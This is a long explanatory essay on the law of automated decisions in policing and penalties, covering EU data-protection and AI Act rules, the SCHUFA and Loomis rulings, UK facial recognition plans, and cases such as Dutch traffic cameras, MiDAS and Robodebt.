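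When police investigate or prevent crime, the EU's Law Enforcement Directive applies instead of the GDPR, and member states have to write its rules into their own law. Article 11 of the directive requires them to prohibit decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. The only exception is for decisions authorised by a law that gives the person at least the right to human intervention. There is no exception for consent, which would mean little from someone in custody. These decisions may use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or biometrics, only with suitable safeguards, and Article 11 bans profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of such data.

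Detention has an adverse legal effect, so under Article 11 the assault suspect's case depends on whether the decision to detain him was based "solely" on automated processing. If the officer only checks that the form is complete, the software has probably made the decision, and the force needs a law that authorises this. If she reads the file, hears from his solicitor and is free to release him, she has probably made it herself. Officers could agree with the software 95% of the time in either case.

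### How a credit score became a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has found a way to apply Article 22 without examining how carefully anyone checked a score. It did so in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after a German company that sells credit scores. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it told her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions, much as a police force might describe risk software as advisory.

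The court divided Article 22 into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability. The second condition was easy to meet because a program had calculated the score. For the third, the court relied on the referring German court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the consumer's score was too low. A score is therefore itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it.

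Under this reasoning, the decision occurs earlier in the process. Even if a bank employee read the woman's application carefully, that would not have changed the result, because the decision the court examined was complete before the file reached the bank.

The court's main reason was that a narrower reading would leave people without protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain how it produced the score, and the bank could not explain it either, because it generally does not have that information.

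After SCHUFA, a company may still produce credit scores if one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies. A law that authorises such scores must let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the result.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a German legal commentary site, pointed out that the CJEU's doubtful step was treating the score as a decision at all, and that it took the crucial fact from the referring court's description of how lenders behave. Anyone who relies on the judgment therefore needs evidence of what usually happens after a low score. A suspect would have to get that evidence from the police, who rarely publish it. Even if officers' decisions usually matched the score, that would not prove they relied on it, since they might have decided the same way without it.

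### Does SCHUFA apply to police scores?

If the same reasoning applies to police, the assault suspect's rating is itself an automated decision, because officers follow it almost every time. The force would then need a law authorising the rating, no matter how conscientious the custody officer was.

There are good arguments for extending it to Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive. Article 11 uses nearly the same words as Article 22, the EU adopted both laws as one package, and a person in a cell needs protection at least as much as a loan applicant. A police force could also avoid Article 11 the same way a lender could avoid Article 22, by saying that the score is only preparation and the officer's signature is the decision.

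However, the CJEU's reasoning relied on the case having three parties. One company refused the woman a loan, but another held the explanation. When a police force runs its own software, the suspect can address every question to that force. The same problem arises if a private vendor calculates the rating and keeps the weights secret, or if a national unit sends ratings to local officers. Police law also often specifies which official must take a decision and on what grounds, whereas a bank can refuse a loan for almost any reason.

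In December 2023, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied SCHUFA to an employment service that scored jobseekers for its own advisers, so it did not treat the number of parties as decisive. It sent the case back for findings on how far the advisers relied on the score. The ruling supports applying SCHUFA within a single public body, but the case fell under the GDPR, and whether SCHUFA also governs Article 11 remains unsettled.

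### Five false hits in six

EU law sets stricter rules for human review of airline passenger data. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send booking data to a national unit, which compares it with police databases and preset criteria for suspicious travel. A person must review each hit individually before the unit passes it on. Police may not rely on the automated processing alone to make a decision that harms a passenger's legal position.

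A Belgian human rights group challenged Belgium's version of these rules, and the CJEU ruled on the case, *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), in June 2022. The court upheld the directive but read it narrowly, partly because the automated checks were unreliable. Human reviewers found that at least five out of six people flagged in 2018 and 2019 had been flagged wrongly.

The court therefore required national rules to give reviewers clear and objective criteria for judging whether a hit really points to terrorism or serious crime. If the reviewer's result differs from the machine's, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's. Passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work, so they can decide whether to go to court.

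The court also ruled out machine-learning systems that can change their own criteria, or the weight they give each one, without human review. It was concerned that nobody might be able to establish why such a system had flagged a particular passenger, who would then have no effective way to challenge the hit.

The judgment interprets the passenger-data directive, so it does not directly govern the assault suspect's detention, but its standard gives a court more to examine than the word "solely" does. Reviewers of passenger data rejected at least five hits in six, while custody officers accept 19 ratings in 20. The officers' software may simply be better, so this difference does not show that they are careless. But their review would fall short of the judgment's standard if the force had given them no criteria for disagreeing, or if they could not find out why a rating was high.

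### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK implemented the Law Enforcement Directive in Part 3 of its Data Protection Act before leaving the EU, and has since loosened the rule on automated decisions. The old section 49 prohibited police from taking significant decisions based solely on automated processing unless a law required or authorised them. Sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018), which came fully into force on 5 February 2026, generally allow such decisions but require safeguards.

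Section 50A treats a decision as "solely" automated unless a person's part in it was "meaningful", so a decision can count as solely automated even if a person was involved. Anyone judging whether that part was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The section does not define "meaningful", and it sets no minimum review time, override rate or level of training. It classes a decision as significant if it has an adverse legal effect or a similarly significant adverse effect.

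The assault suspect's rating is a profile, and the decision to hold him came largely from profiling, which counts against the force. But the test concerns the officer's part in his case. Evidence that she spent 15 seconds on the rating, or that supervisors questioned every departure from it, would suggest that her involvement was not meaningful. A note of what she learned from him and his partner would suggest that it was. Under SCHUFA, the rating could count as the decision either way.

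Section 50B sets a stricter rule for sensitive data, which includes health, ethnicity and biometric data that identify someone. Police must have meaningful human involvement in any significant decision that relies even partly on such data, unless the person has explicitly consented or the law requires or authorises the decision. The suspect's age, address and past arrests are not on the Act's list of sensitive data, but adding a face match or a record of mental illness to the formula would bring the rating under the stricter rule.

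Other significant automated decisions need the safeguards in section 50C. The police must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. This gives people a right to human review, but mostly after the decision and only if they ask.

Police can avoid even these duties if an exemption is necessary for reasons such as preventing or investigating crime or protecting public security. An officer must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful involvement. Suppose software adds a driver to a list of cars for patrols to stop. Telling him could ruin the investigation, so the force might rely on the exemption and have an officer check the entry later that day. If a patrol stops him that morning, he is coerced before the officer has reviewed the entry. The stricter rule on sensitive data still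 applies, so software could not put him on the list because of a face match alone unless a law required or authorised it.

Section 50D lets ministers change the test through regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. The regulations can declare that human involvement in a particular kind of case is or is not meaningful, and can amend section 50A itself. A minister could use this power to require reviewers to see the underlying evidence, or to declare that a single click counts as meaningful involvement.

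Police powers provide a separate safeguard. In England and Wales, the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 lets a custody officer hold someone after charge only on certain grounds, such as a reasonable belief that detention is necessary to stop that person from offending. The officer must hold that belief himself. In *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (1996), the House of Lords held that an officer making an arrest may rely on information from others, but that a superior's order alone does not give him reasonable suspicion. By analogy, an officer may treat a risk rating as information but not as an instruction. The case predates this kind of software, so it is uncertain how much weight a court would let an officer give a rating.

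### What the EU AI Act bans

The tests in data protection law concern who took a decision, while the EU's AI Act of 2024 bans some systems outright. Article 5(1)(d) prohibits using AI to assess or predict the risk that someone will commit a crime if the assessment is based solely on profiling or on the person's personality traits and characteristics. The Act's preamble gives nationality, place of residence, number of children, debt and type of car as examples of such characteristics.

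An exception covers AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity. Police with fingerprints from a burglary could use AI to help assess whether a suspect took part. They could not use AI to predict from a teenager's address and family that he will become a burglar. Having a person sign off on that prediction would not bring it within the exception, because there would be no facts about a crime for that person to assess.

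The assault suspect's rating lies between these examples. Police have evidence about the assault, but the software ignores it and uses only his age, address and past arrests. It also predicts a future crime, while the exception concerns involvement in a criminal activity. On a strict reading, the Act bans the rating. One argument for allowing it is that the Act's list of high-risk systems, which it regulates rather than bans, includes tools that assess the risk of reoffending not solely on the basis of profiling, as well as tools that assess past criminal behaviour. The rating would be more likely to be lawful if the software also used the facts of the alleged assault. The Act allows some tools of this kind, but the word "solely" matters as much here as it does in Article 22.

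The ban applies only to AI systems. Operation LASER's point scores, which Los Angeles analysts could add up by hand, might well fall outside it, even though officers used the resulting list to visit people's homes.

### Biometric matches and the second pair of eyes

The AI Act bans live facial recognition by police in public places except for certain purposes. These include preventing a threat to life or a terrorist attack and, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, finding suspects in listed offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Even for these purposes, Article 5(3) forbids any decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the system's output. Article 26(10) has the same rule for retrospective searches. Neither provision specifies how much other evidence police need, so both are vaguer than Detroit's rule on photo line-ups.

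Article 14(5) bars anyone from acting on an identification by a remote biometric system until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. But according to the wording that Blue Note Logic, a software firm, reproduces, EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. A mistaken identification is most likely to lead to force or detention in these areas.

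The two-person rule is also weaker than it appears. It requires separate checks, but both people can use the same evidence. According to the preamble on artificialintelligenceact.eu, one of them can be the system's operator, and automatic logs may be enough to record the checks. If each reviewer caught one wrong match in five and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch 36% of wrong matches (1 − 0.8²). But two people comparing the same photographs will often be misled by the same resemblance, so the true figure is probably closer to 20%.

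### Preparatory tasks and high-risk systems

The AI Act imposes duties for the high-risk systems it lists, whether or not a human makes the final decision. Makers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias and override them. In principle, this avoids disputes over whether the human or the machine decided. Eticas found that an officer's approval took VioGén outside a Spanish law on automated acts. Under the AI Act, such approval would not take a risk score out of the high-risk category.

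Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the list if they do not pose a significant risk, for instance because they do not materially influence decisions. A system can qualify if it only performs a preparatory task for an assessment, which might cover software that translates witness statements or puts case files in date order. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The assault suspect's risk rating is a profile, so the system that produces it cannot be exempt, even if the police force describes the rating as preparation for an officer's decision.

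Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when someone makes a significant decision about them on the basis of a high-risk system's output. The decision need not be based *solely* on that output. The suspect could therefore ask what part the rating played even if the custody officer's review was thorough, although EU or national law can restrict the right.

### What the 2026 Omnibus postponed

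Many of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. According to its preamble, the technical standards and the national bodies meant to assess compliance were late. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, reports that the date for listed high-risk systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review confirms that the new date covers law enforcement systems.

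The postponement covers Articles 6 to 27, the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. The bans in Article 5 are in a different chapter, and the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the ones relevant here still apply from February 2025.

| Provision of the AI Act | Effect | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(d) | Bans predicting that someone will offend solely from a profile or personality | 2 February 2025 |
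| Article 5(3) | Bans adverse decisions based solely on a live biometric match | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 6(3) | Exempts preparatory tasks, but never profiling | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14(5) | Requires two people to verify a biometric match, unless the law waives it for police | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26(10) | Bans adverse decisions based solely on a retrospective biometric match | 2 December 2027 |

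The AI Act forbids police to detain someone solely because of a live facial recognition match, but no such rule will be in force for retrospective searches until December 2027. Retrospective searches have led to the best-documented wrongful arrests. Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive still covers an arrest that follows automatically from a search, though a force can argue that a human made the decision because an officer glanced at the photographs.

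The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter containing the right to an explanation, so the right has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so probably no one can use the right before then.

### Considering a score without relying on it

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. Its best-known ruling on risk scores is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A report for the sentencing judge included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool, which rated him high risk. The judge mentioned this when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years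 of supervision.

Loomis argued that using the scores denied him due process, partly because the company kept its method secret, so he could not check their accuracy. The court rejected his appeal but limited how judges could use COMPAS. They may consider a score, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The score also cannot be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

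Reports containing COMPAS scores must also include warnings to the judge that the company has not disclosed how it weights the factors, that nobody had completed a validation study for Wisconsin's population, and that some research questioned whether the tool disproportionately rated minority offenders as high-risk. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to stress that a court may *consider* COMPAS but may not *rely* on it.

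That line is hard to enforce. The trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores, and the Supreme Court accepted this. He may well have been right, but no one could test his claim, because he had already seen the scores. A judge who has read "high risk" can usually find other reasons in the file for a longer sentence.

*Loomis* and SCHUFA also require different evidence. A court applying *Loomis* reads the reasons in one case, so it would not matter that officials agreed with the score 95% of the time if each decision came with adequate independent reasons. SCHUFA depends on whether decision-makers usually follow the score, so good reasons in one file would not stop the score from counting as the decision. The American test is easier for an agency to satisfy on paper, while the European test could apply to a score that officers follow because it is nearly always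 right.

*Loomis* binds only Wisconsin's courts and concerns sentencing, not police custody. If the assault suspect had been arrested in the United States without a warrant, a judge would normally have to find within 48 hours probable cause to believe he had committed a crime. A prediction about his future could not establish probable cause. The rating could matter later, when a judge decides on bail under rules that vary by state.

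Federal agencies face a test closer to SCHUFA's. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office imposed extra duties, including human oversight, when an AI output is "a principal basis" for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The memorandum does not bind local police or state courts.

### Britain's planned facial recognition law

Britain has no statute specifically about facial recognition. Police rely on their common-law powers, data protection and equality law, and codes of practice. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that this framework left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force had also not done enough to check its software for bias. It argued that an officer always checked a match before anyone acted on it, but the court held that this did not satisfy the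 force's equality duty, because people also make mistakes, particularly when identifying faces.

On 4 November 2026 the government announced that it would legislate on police use of facial recognition. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says that police use will have to be proportionate and based on intelligence that wanted people could be in the area. Forces will need independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog will be able to ask a court for an injunction against a force that breaks the rules, and the government will write a statutory code of practice with the watchdog's advice. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) adds that the framework will also cover similar technologies and other public bodies.

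The plan follows a consultation that drew 13,845 responses. Many respondents wanted police to use live facial recognition only when less intrusive methods would not work, according to Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality*. The government agreed that use should be necessary and proportionate, but it will not make the seriousness of the crime the sole criterion. It also plans to use the technology for general immigration enforcement.

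People disagree about how much of this Parliament should put in the statute itself. In *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (2026), the legal scholar Gikay proposes an act that sets general rules and key safeguards, with the details left to secondary legislation so that the law can keep up with the technology. The ICO's *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) supports clearer rules but insists that data protection law remain central.

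The government intends to put the new rules in a Police Reform Bill, which will also cover some private uses, according to Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute wants UK to make retail facial recognition code mandatory*. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan on 17 November 2026, when the bill was not yet before Parliament. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked which safeguards would be in the act and which only in the code, how police would measure necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise.

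The Home Office's announcement quotes Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, who is reassured by "a real police officer making the final decision". It does not specify what the officer must check for the decision to count as hers. For now, that depends on section 50A and the ordinary law of arrest. If an officer detains a passer-by because of an alert without being meaningfully involved in the decision, the stricter rule for sensitive data applies, and the force must show that the law required or authorised an automated decision.

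## Which penalties do machines already impose?

Traffic fines are the most common penalty handled mostly by machines. Dutch authorities issued 7,570,861 of them in 2025, in a country of about 18 million people, and only 7.8% followed a roadside stop, according to CJIB's *Overtredingen 2025 Wet administratiefrechtelijke handhaving verkeersvoorschriften (Wahv), ofwel Wet Mulder* (2026). CJIB is the government agency that collects the fines. In the other cases, the authorities had a number plate but usually did not know who was driving.

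The Netherlands took minor traffic offences out of its criminal courts in 1990 because so many drivers ignored settlement offers that police, prosecutors and judges could not keep up. Under the new law, the Wahv, an official imposes a fine directly and the recipient must pay or appeal. The first full evaluation of the law, *Evaluatie Wet administratiefrechtelijke handhaving verkeersvoorschriften* (de Wilde and Nauta, 2025), reports that machines detect about 75% of the offences.

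### From the roadside to the letterbox

Suppose a car covers a three-kilometre stretch of Dutch motorway in 100 seconds. Cameras at both ends record its plate and the time, and a computer works out an average speed of 108 km/h. If this is over the limit after a correction for measurement error, the pictures and data go to CJIB, the national fine-collection agency. Software reads the plate, and staff try to read any plate the software cannot. If they also fail, they drop the case, according to a government letter to the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house.

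CJIB officers then look at the photographs from fixed and average-speed cameras and establish whether there was an offence, while police officers do this for mobile radar, according to CJIB's *Besluit n.a.v. WOO-verzoek van 20 oktober 2023* (2024). The officer doesn't set the fine, which a computer takes from a fixed list, and nobody asks at this stage whether the driver had a good reason. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale this is level 5, where a machine proposes and a person approves, although the rest of the process is almost fully automatic.

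The fine then goes to the car's registered keeper. The keeper has a right to pass it on only if they can show that someone took the car against their will, that a business had rented it out for three months or less, or that they no longer owned it. A signed statement from the real driver is not enough. In *Falk v. the Netherlands* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights accepted this rule in the case of a man who said he had lent his car to someone else. The court took into account that he could appeal.

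A vehicle's keeper has six weeks to appeal to the public prosecutor and does not have to pay in the meantime, according to *Achtergrondinformatie wet Mulder*, a guide from the Dutch legal aid board (Raad voor Rechtsbijstand). In 2023, recipients appealed against just over 6% of fines and prosecutors annulled about a third of those, or roughly 2% of all fines. The 2% figure does not measure how often cameras make mistakes, because it includes parking fines and others that an officer issued in person, and because many people pay a fine without checking it.

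Taking a case on to a judge requires a deposit equal to the fine, up to €225, plus €9 in costs. Judges often waive the deposit for people who cannot afford it. Fewer than 1% of fines reach a judge.

The first appeal has not always worked as the law intended. From August 2022 until October 2023, the prosecutors' office did not give people a hearing even when they asked for one, because it did not have enough staff. The appeal court ruled that this was no excuse and began cutting fines by 25% for people who had appealed without professional help.

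If the keeper does nothing, the fine rises by 50% and then doubles, so the average fine of €112.82 becomes €338.46. After that, CJIB can take the money from a bank account or send a bailiff, and the state can take away the keeper's driving licence, put the car out of use or, with a judge's permission, detain the keeper. Detention is now rare and used only for people who can pay but refuse to. CJIB eventually collects 93% of fines.

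### Did anyone impose this fine?

Dutch judges have had to decide whether a fine is lawful if nobody considered the individual case. *Geautomatiseerd handhaven, zonder automatische verificatie van bijzondere omstandigheden* (Verbaan, 2016) describes the dispute, which was over a €130 fine for a missed vehicle inspection. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, found the missed inspection without a camera, by comparing its register of number plates with its register of inspections.

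In July 2015 the appeal court in Arnhem-Leeuwarden found that no authorised official had imposed the fine. It believed the process was fully automatic, produced a fine in every case and left too little room for special circumstances. The Supreme Court overturned that ruling in February 2016, holding that an official's power to impose a fine does not depend on first checking for special circumstances. *Vragen van het lid Kooiman (SP)* (Kooiman and Van der Steur, 2016) records that when an opposition member of parliament asked whether RDW would change its system, the justice minister replied that he saw no reason for a change.

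Today an RDW officer decides whether to impose each fine after the computer finds a mismatch, but the Supreme Court's ruling leaves the officer very little to decide. Whether such a small role would count as meaningful under data protection law is a separate question.

### Cameras that judge what a driver is holding

Unlike a speed camera, which measures speed, a camera that checks for phone use has to interpret a picture. The Dutch *focusflitser*, a movable roadside camera first used in May 2025, uses AI to look for drivers holding a phone. According to Welingelichte Kringen's *Deze flitser meet je snelheid niet* (2026), it deletes pictures in which it finds no device and sends the others to CJIB, where an officer decides whether there was an offence. The fine for a car driver is €440, and the keeper can view the photograph online.

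The number of fines for holding a phone, including those from police officers and police cameras, rose from 165,408 in 2024 to 248,020 in 2025. Westerwolde Actueel's *Meer boetes voor de meeste verkeersovertredingen in 2025* (2026) reports that the new cameras accounted for more than 73,000 of the 2025 fines. In the first four months of 2026, they produced 79,014 of the 134,752 phone fines, according to Security Management's *Meer verkeersovertredingen geconstateerd voor gevaarlijk rijgedrag*. From May to August there were another 123,930 phone offences, 56% more than a year earlier, and Hart van Nederland's *Fors meer verkeersboetes, mede door extra controles* (2026) attributes the whole increase to the cameras. The total for the first eight months of 2026 is already higher than for all of 2025, although there are only about 40 of the new cameras.

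These totals count fines and leave out pictures that officers rejected, so they don't measure how often the software is wrong. Human review does not catch everything. In November 2023 Tim Hansen, a Dutch IT specialist, received a €380 fine after an older type of police phone-detection camera photographed him. He said he had been scratching his head and had nothing in his hand.

Errors can also occur after a camera has correctly photographed an offence. Between 2021 and 2023, a fault in Queensland, Australia, added double penalty points to the records of drivers caught on camera without a properly worn seat belt. Nearly 2,000 people wrongly received licence sanctions. A reviewer who checked only the photograph would have seen a real offence and had no reason to object.

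### New York's 3,800 wrong tickets

Cameras on buses run by New York's transit authority, the MTA, photograph cars blocking bus lanes and stops. The system checks where and when a car was standing, and tickets rise from $50 for a first offence to $250 for repeat offences, according to City of New York's *MTA bus camera violations*. Streetsblog NYC's *Ace in the Hole* (2025) reports that by December 2024, cameras were issuing 93% of the city's bus-lane and bus-stop tickets.

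In 2024 about 3,800 of the tickets were wrong. The MTA attributed about 800 to a programming error by Hayden AI, which supplies the system. About 3,000 more went out during a 60-day period when drivers should have received only warnings, according to OPB's *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers* (2025). The warning period was meant to expose such faults before anyone had to pay.

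The city's transport department says a person reviews every camera ticket. Its red-light, speed and bus-lane cameras produce more than 40,000 tickets a day, NBC New York reports. At 30 seconds a ticket, reviewing them would take about 333 hours a day, or about 48 people with no other duties. The department would not say how many reviewers it has or explain how they had missed the errors.

Even a careful reviewer might have missed these errors. A photograph of a car in a bus lane looks the same during a warning period as afterwards, and a reviewer who trusts the system's map will not notice that parking is legal at that spot. To catch the errors, reviewers would have needed to know when the warning period ended on each route and to have an independent map of the parking rules.

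Drivers had to get the mistakes corrected themselves. George Han, who had parked legally, contested his tickets with little success and got letters of apology only after a television station reported the story. The MTA then cancelled the mistaken tickets and refunded anyone who had paid. Because the sums were small and the MTA knew which tickets were affected, it could undo most of the harm.

### Debts that came from averages

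Government programs in Michigan and Australia accused people of owing money based on earnings that nobody had measured. Both programs used fixed rules written by people, rather than machine learning, to identify the alleged debts.

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. It compared weekly benefit claims with employers' quarterly wage reports. In some cases it spread a quarter's wages evenly over all 13 weeks. Suppose a waitress earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost her job, and truthfully reported no earnings for the next eight. MiDAS would assign $500 in earnings to every week and treat her as having hidden income in each of the last eight.

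The system then sent her a questionnaire, often through an online account that people no longer checked once their benefits had ended. If she did not reply within ten days, the system could find that she had committed fraud, leaving her to prove her innocence. She owed the benefits back with interest, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. The agency took tax refunds and part of people's wages, sometimes before they knew they had been accused.

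For almost two years, MiDAS made many of these findings without any human involvement. When the agency later reviewed 22,427 of them, it found no fraud in 93%. It had refunded about $21 million by 2017. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court allowed victims, some of whom had gone bankrupt by then, to sue the state for damages under its constitution, and the state agreed to pay another $20 million.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which expanded nationally in 2016, made the same kind of inference over a whole year. It divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 and compared the result with what they had reported each fortnight. Someone who worked for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half could appear to have cheated. Officials used to check such mismatches with employers, but Robodebt required recipients to explain them, sometimes with payslips from jobs they had left years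 earlier. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

The Australian government cut people's benefits, used debt collectors and seized tax refunds. Deanna Amato learned of her alleged debt when the government took her refund of about A$1,700. After she sued, officials obtained her actual earnings and calculated that she owed A$1.48. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt had no lawful basis, because her average income could not prove what she had earned in a particular fortnight.

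According to the judge who approved a later settlement, the government claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. It refunded the money, dropped the remaining debts and agreed in 2020 to pay A$112 million in compensation. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

Each program calculated correctly from a false premise, so a search for software bugs would not have found the fault, but someone could have found it by asking for a few weeks of payslips.

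### One speed limit, 52 programs

Speeding laws look easy to automate. Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, points out that speeding is usually a strict liability offence, meaning a driver's reasons do not affect guilt, so a program apparently only has to compare the car's speed with the limit.

In 2013, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti recorded a car's speed throughout an hour-long commute and gave the readings and the speed limits to 52 programmers, who worked separately. Robohub's *We Robot conference 2 law as algorithm* reports that even a rule as simple as a speed limit needed unexpected thought. For the same journey, the programmers' programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit.

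*Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes programmers who had to settle points that traffic law leaves open because police officers rarely face them. One was whether each reading above the limit is a separate offence or a continuous run of them counts as one. If a sensor takes a reading every second, ten minutes of speeding could be 600 offences or one. If the programmer allows a small margin for error, the program may issue no ticket at all.

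Some of the programmers had instructions to apply the letter of the law and others its intent. A third group received a specification that lawyers had reviewed, and its results varied less but still differed. Agencies can therefore reduce this variation by settling questions of interpretation before anyone writes code, and publishing the answers. Dutch average-speed cameras avoid the worst of the variation because they produce one average speed for the whole stretch of road.

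### Safer roads and fewer stops

The strongest reason to automate fines is that cameras seem to prevent injuries. In 2010, Cecilia Wilson and colleagues reviewed 35 studies of speed cameras for the Cochrane Collaboration, which assesses medical evidence. All the studies that measured crashes found that they fell near cameras, by 8% to 49%. None of the studies was a randomised trial, and authorities often install cameras after an unusually bad year, when crashes would probably have fallen anyway. But the better studies allow for this, and the direction of the results is consistent, so the benefit is probably real, although its size is uncertain.

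Voters in Houston, Texas, had the city's red-light cameras removed in 2010. Justin Gallagher and Paul Fisher found that crashes between cars at right angles then went up, but other crashes, such as rear-end collisions, went down. They found no evidence that the cameras had made the junctions safer overall. The MTA says that with its cameras, bus crashes have fallen by 20% and buses are 5% faster, but other changes to bus routes or traffic could account for some of the difference.

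Cameras also make fines less dependent on whom an officer chooses to stop. In a 2024 study of Chicago, Wenfei Xu and colleagues found that the racial make-up of drivers who got speed-camera tickets roughly matched that of the drivers on the road, while police stopped a disproportionate number of black drivers. Fines by post also spare drivers a police stop, which can turn violent. In San Francisco, a misread plate led officers to point guns at Denise Green. When the same error leads to a fine by post, the car's registered keeper may lose some money and spend an afternoon on paperwork.

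Traffic cameras can apply the same rule to every driver and still lead to more fines for residents of some neighbourhoods. *ProPublica* reported in 2022 that households in Chicago's mostly black and Hispanic postcodes had received camera tickets at about twice the rate of those in mostly white ones. This can happen because people in some neighbourhoods drive more often on wide, fast roads with cameras. Redesigning those roads might slow traffic without fining anyone.

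### When nothing goes unpunished

Legislators tend to set fines on the assumption that most offenders escape. Suppose a driver holds his phone on 200 trips a year and has a one in 1,000 chance of being caught each time. At €440 a fine, he can expect to pay €88 a year. If cameras raise the chance to one in 50, that rises to €1,760 for the same behaviour. He could put the phone away, as most people would want, but the expected punishment if he doesn't is now 20 times as heavy, without any vote to increase it.

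The Dutch register check shows how penalties can accumulate when detection is complete. RDW compares its records with insurers' every day, so de Wilde and Nauta put the chance of catching an uninsured vehicle at 100%. RDW used to impose a new fine every three months while the vehicle remained uninsured. Some of the people fined had scrapped a car, or kept a moped in pieces in a shed, without telling RDW. A single oversight could lead to a long series of fines and surcharges, and the state detained some people who did not pay.

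An officer who saw the moped would have told the owner to fill in a form. RDW has since tried to restore some of this discretion. It fines people for being uninsured only twice a year, writes to them first, and contacts those who are accumulating fines. The fine for an uninsured car is still €500, or €1,500 after both surcharges, and people are often uninsured because they are already in debt.

Hartzog, Conti, Nelson and Shay argued in 2015 that designers should keep some inefficiency in automated enforcement, because delay and effort limit how much power the state can use. But discretion also has a poor record, and the Chicago stops suggest who loses when officers decide whom to let go. Published exceptions, such as a warning for a first minor offence, would be fairer than either inefficiency or discretion.

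Governments may resist such rules because they earn money from enforcement. The Dutch fines of 2025 were worth about €854 million before surcharges and successful appeals. De Wilde and Nauta found that the rates had risen by more than 220% since 1994, about three times as much as prices, partly because governments had raised them to close budget gaps. Hart van Nederland's *Verkeersboetes in 2024 en 2025 volgens rechters te veel verhoogd* (2026) reports that in July 2026 judges reduced three fines to their 2023 level because they considered the later increases unreasonable, but left a fourth fine unchanged.

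### What makes a machine-made fine tolerable

People can accept an automatic penalty more easily if it follows from a fact that someone measured, if it is small and reversible, and if they can challenge it before they pay. The systems differ widely on these points:

| | What the machine establishes | Amount at stake | Challenge before payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch speed fine | A measured speed | €80 on average | Yes |
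| Dutch phone-camera fine | A possible phone in a picture | €440 for car drivers | Yes |
| New York bus-lane ticket | A car's place and time | $50 to $250 | Yes, but it failed at least one driver |
| MiDAS | Weekly income and fraud, both inferred | The benefits plus up to four times as much | In theory, but many people missed the notice |
| Robodebt | Fortnightly income, inferred | About A$4,000 on average | Not always, as the state could seize money first |

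Whether a penalty rests on a measured fact matters mainly because it determines who has to produce the evidence. A Dutch driver can check the photograph for a phone, whereas an Australian who received a Robodebt letter was given an average of her income and had to find evidence of her actual earnings herself. An agency should not be able to impose a penalty automatically unless it can show the recipient what she did and when.

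The burden of a fine depends on the recipient's income. A €440 fine is roughly 30 hours' pay at the Dutch minimum wage. People can now pay in instalments if they owe at least €75, but someone with a smaller fine may have to wait until a surcharge raises the debt to that amount. CJIB, the collection agency, calls for a lower threshold and lower surcharges in *(Verkeers)boetes en oplopende betalingsproblemen* (2026). Since June 2025 it has also been able to waive surcharges in cases of hardship. By the end of February 2026 it had received only about 760 requests and granted nearly 390, according to a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2026).

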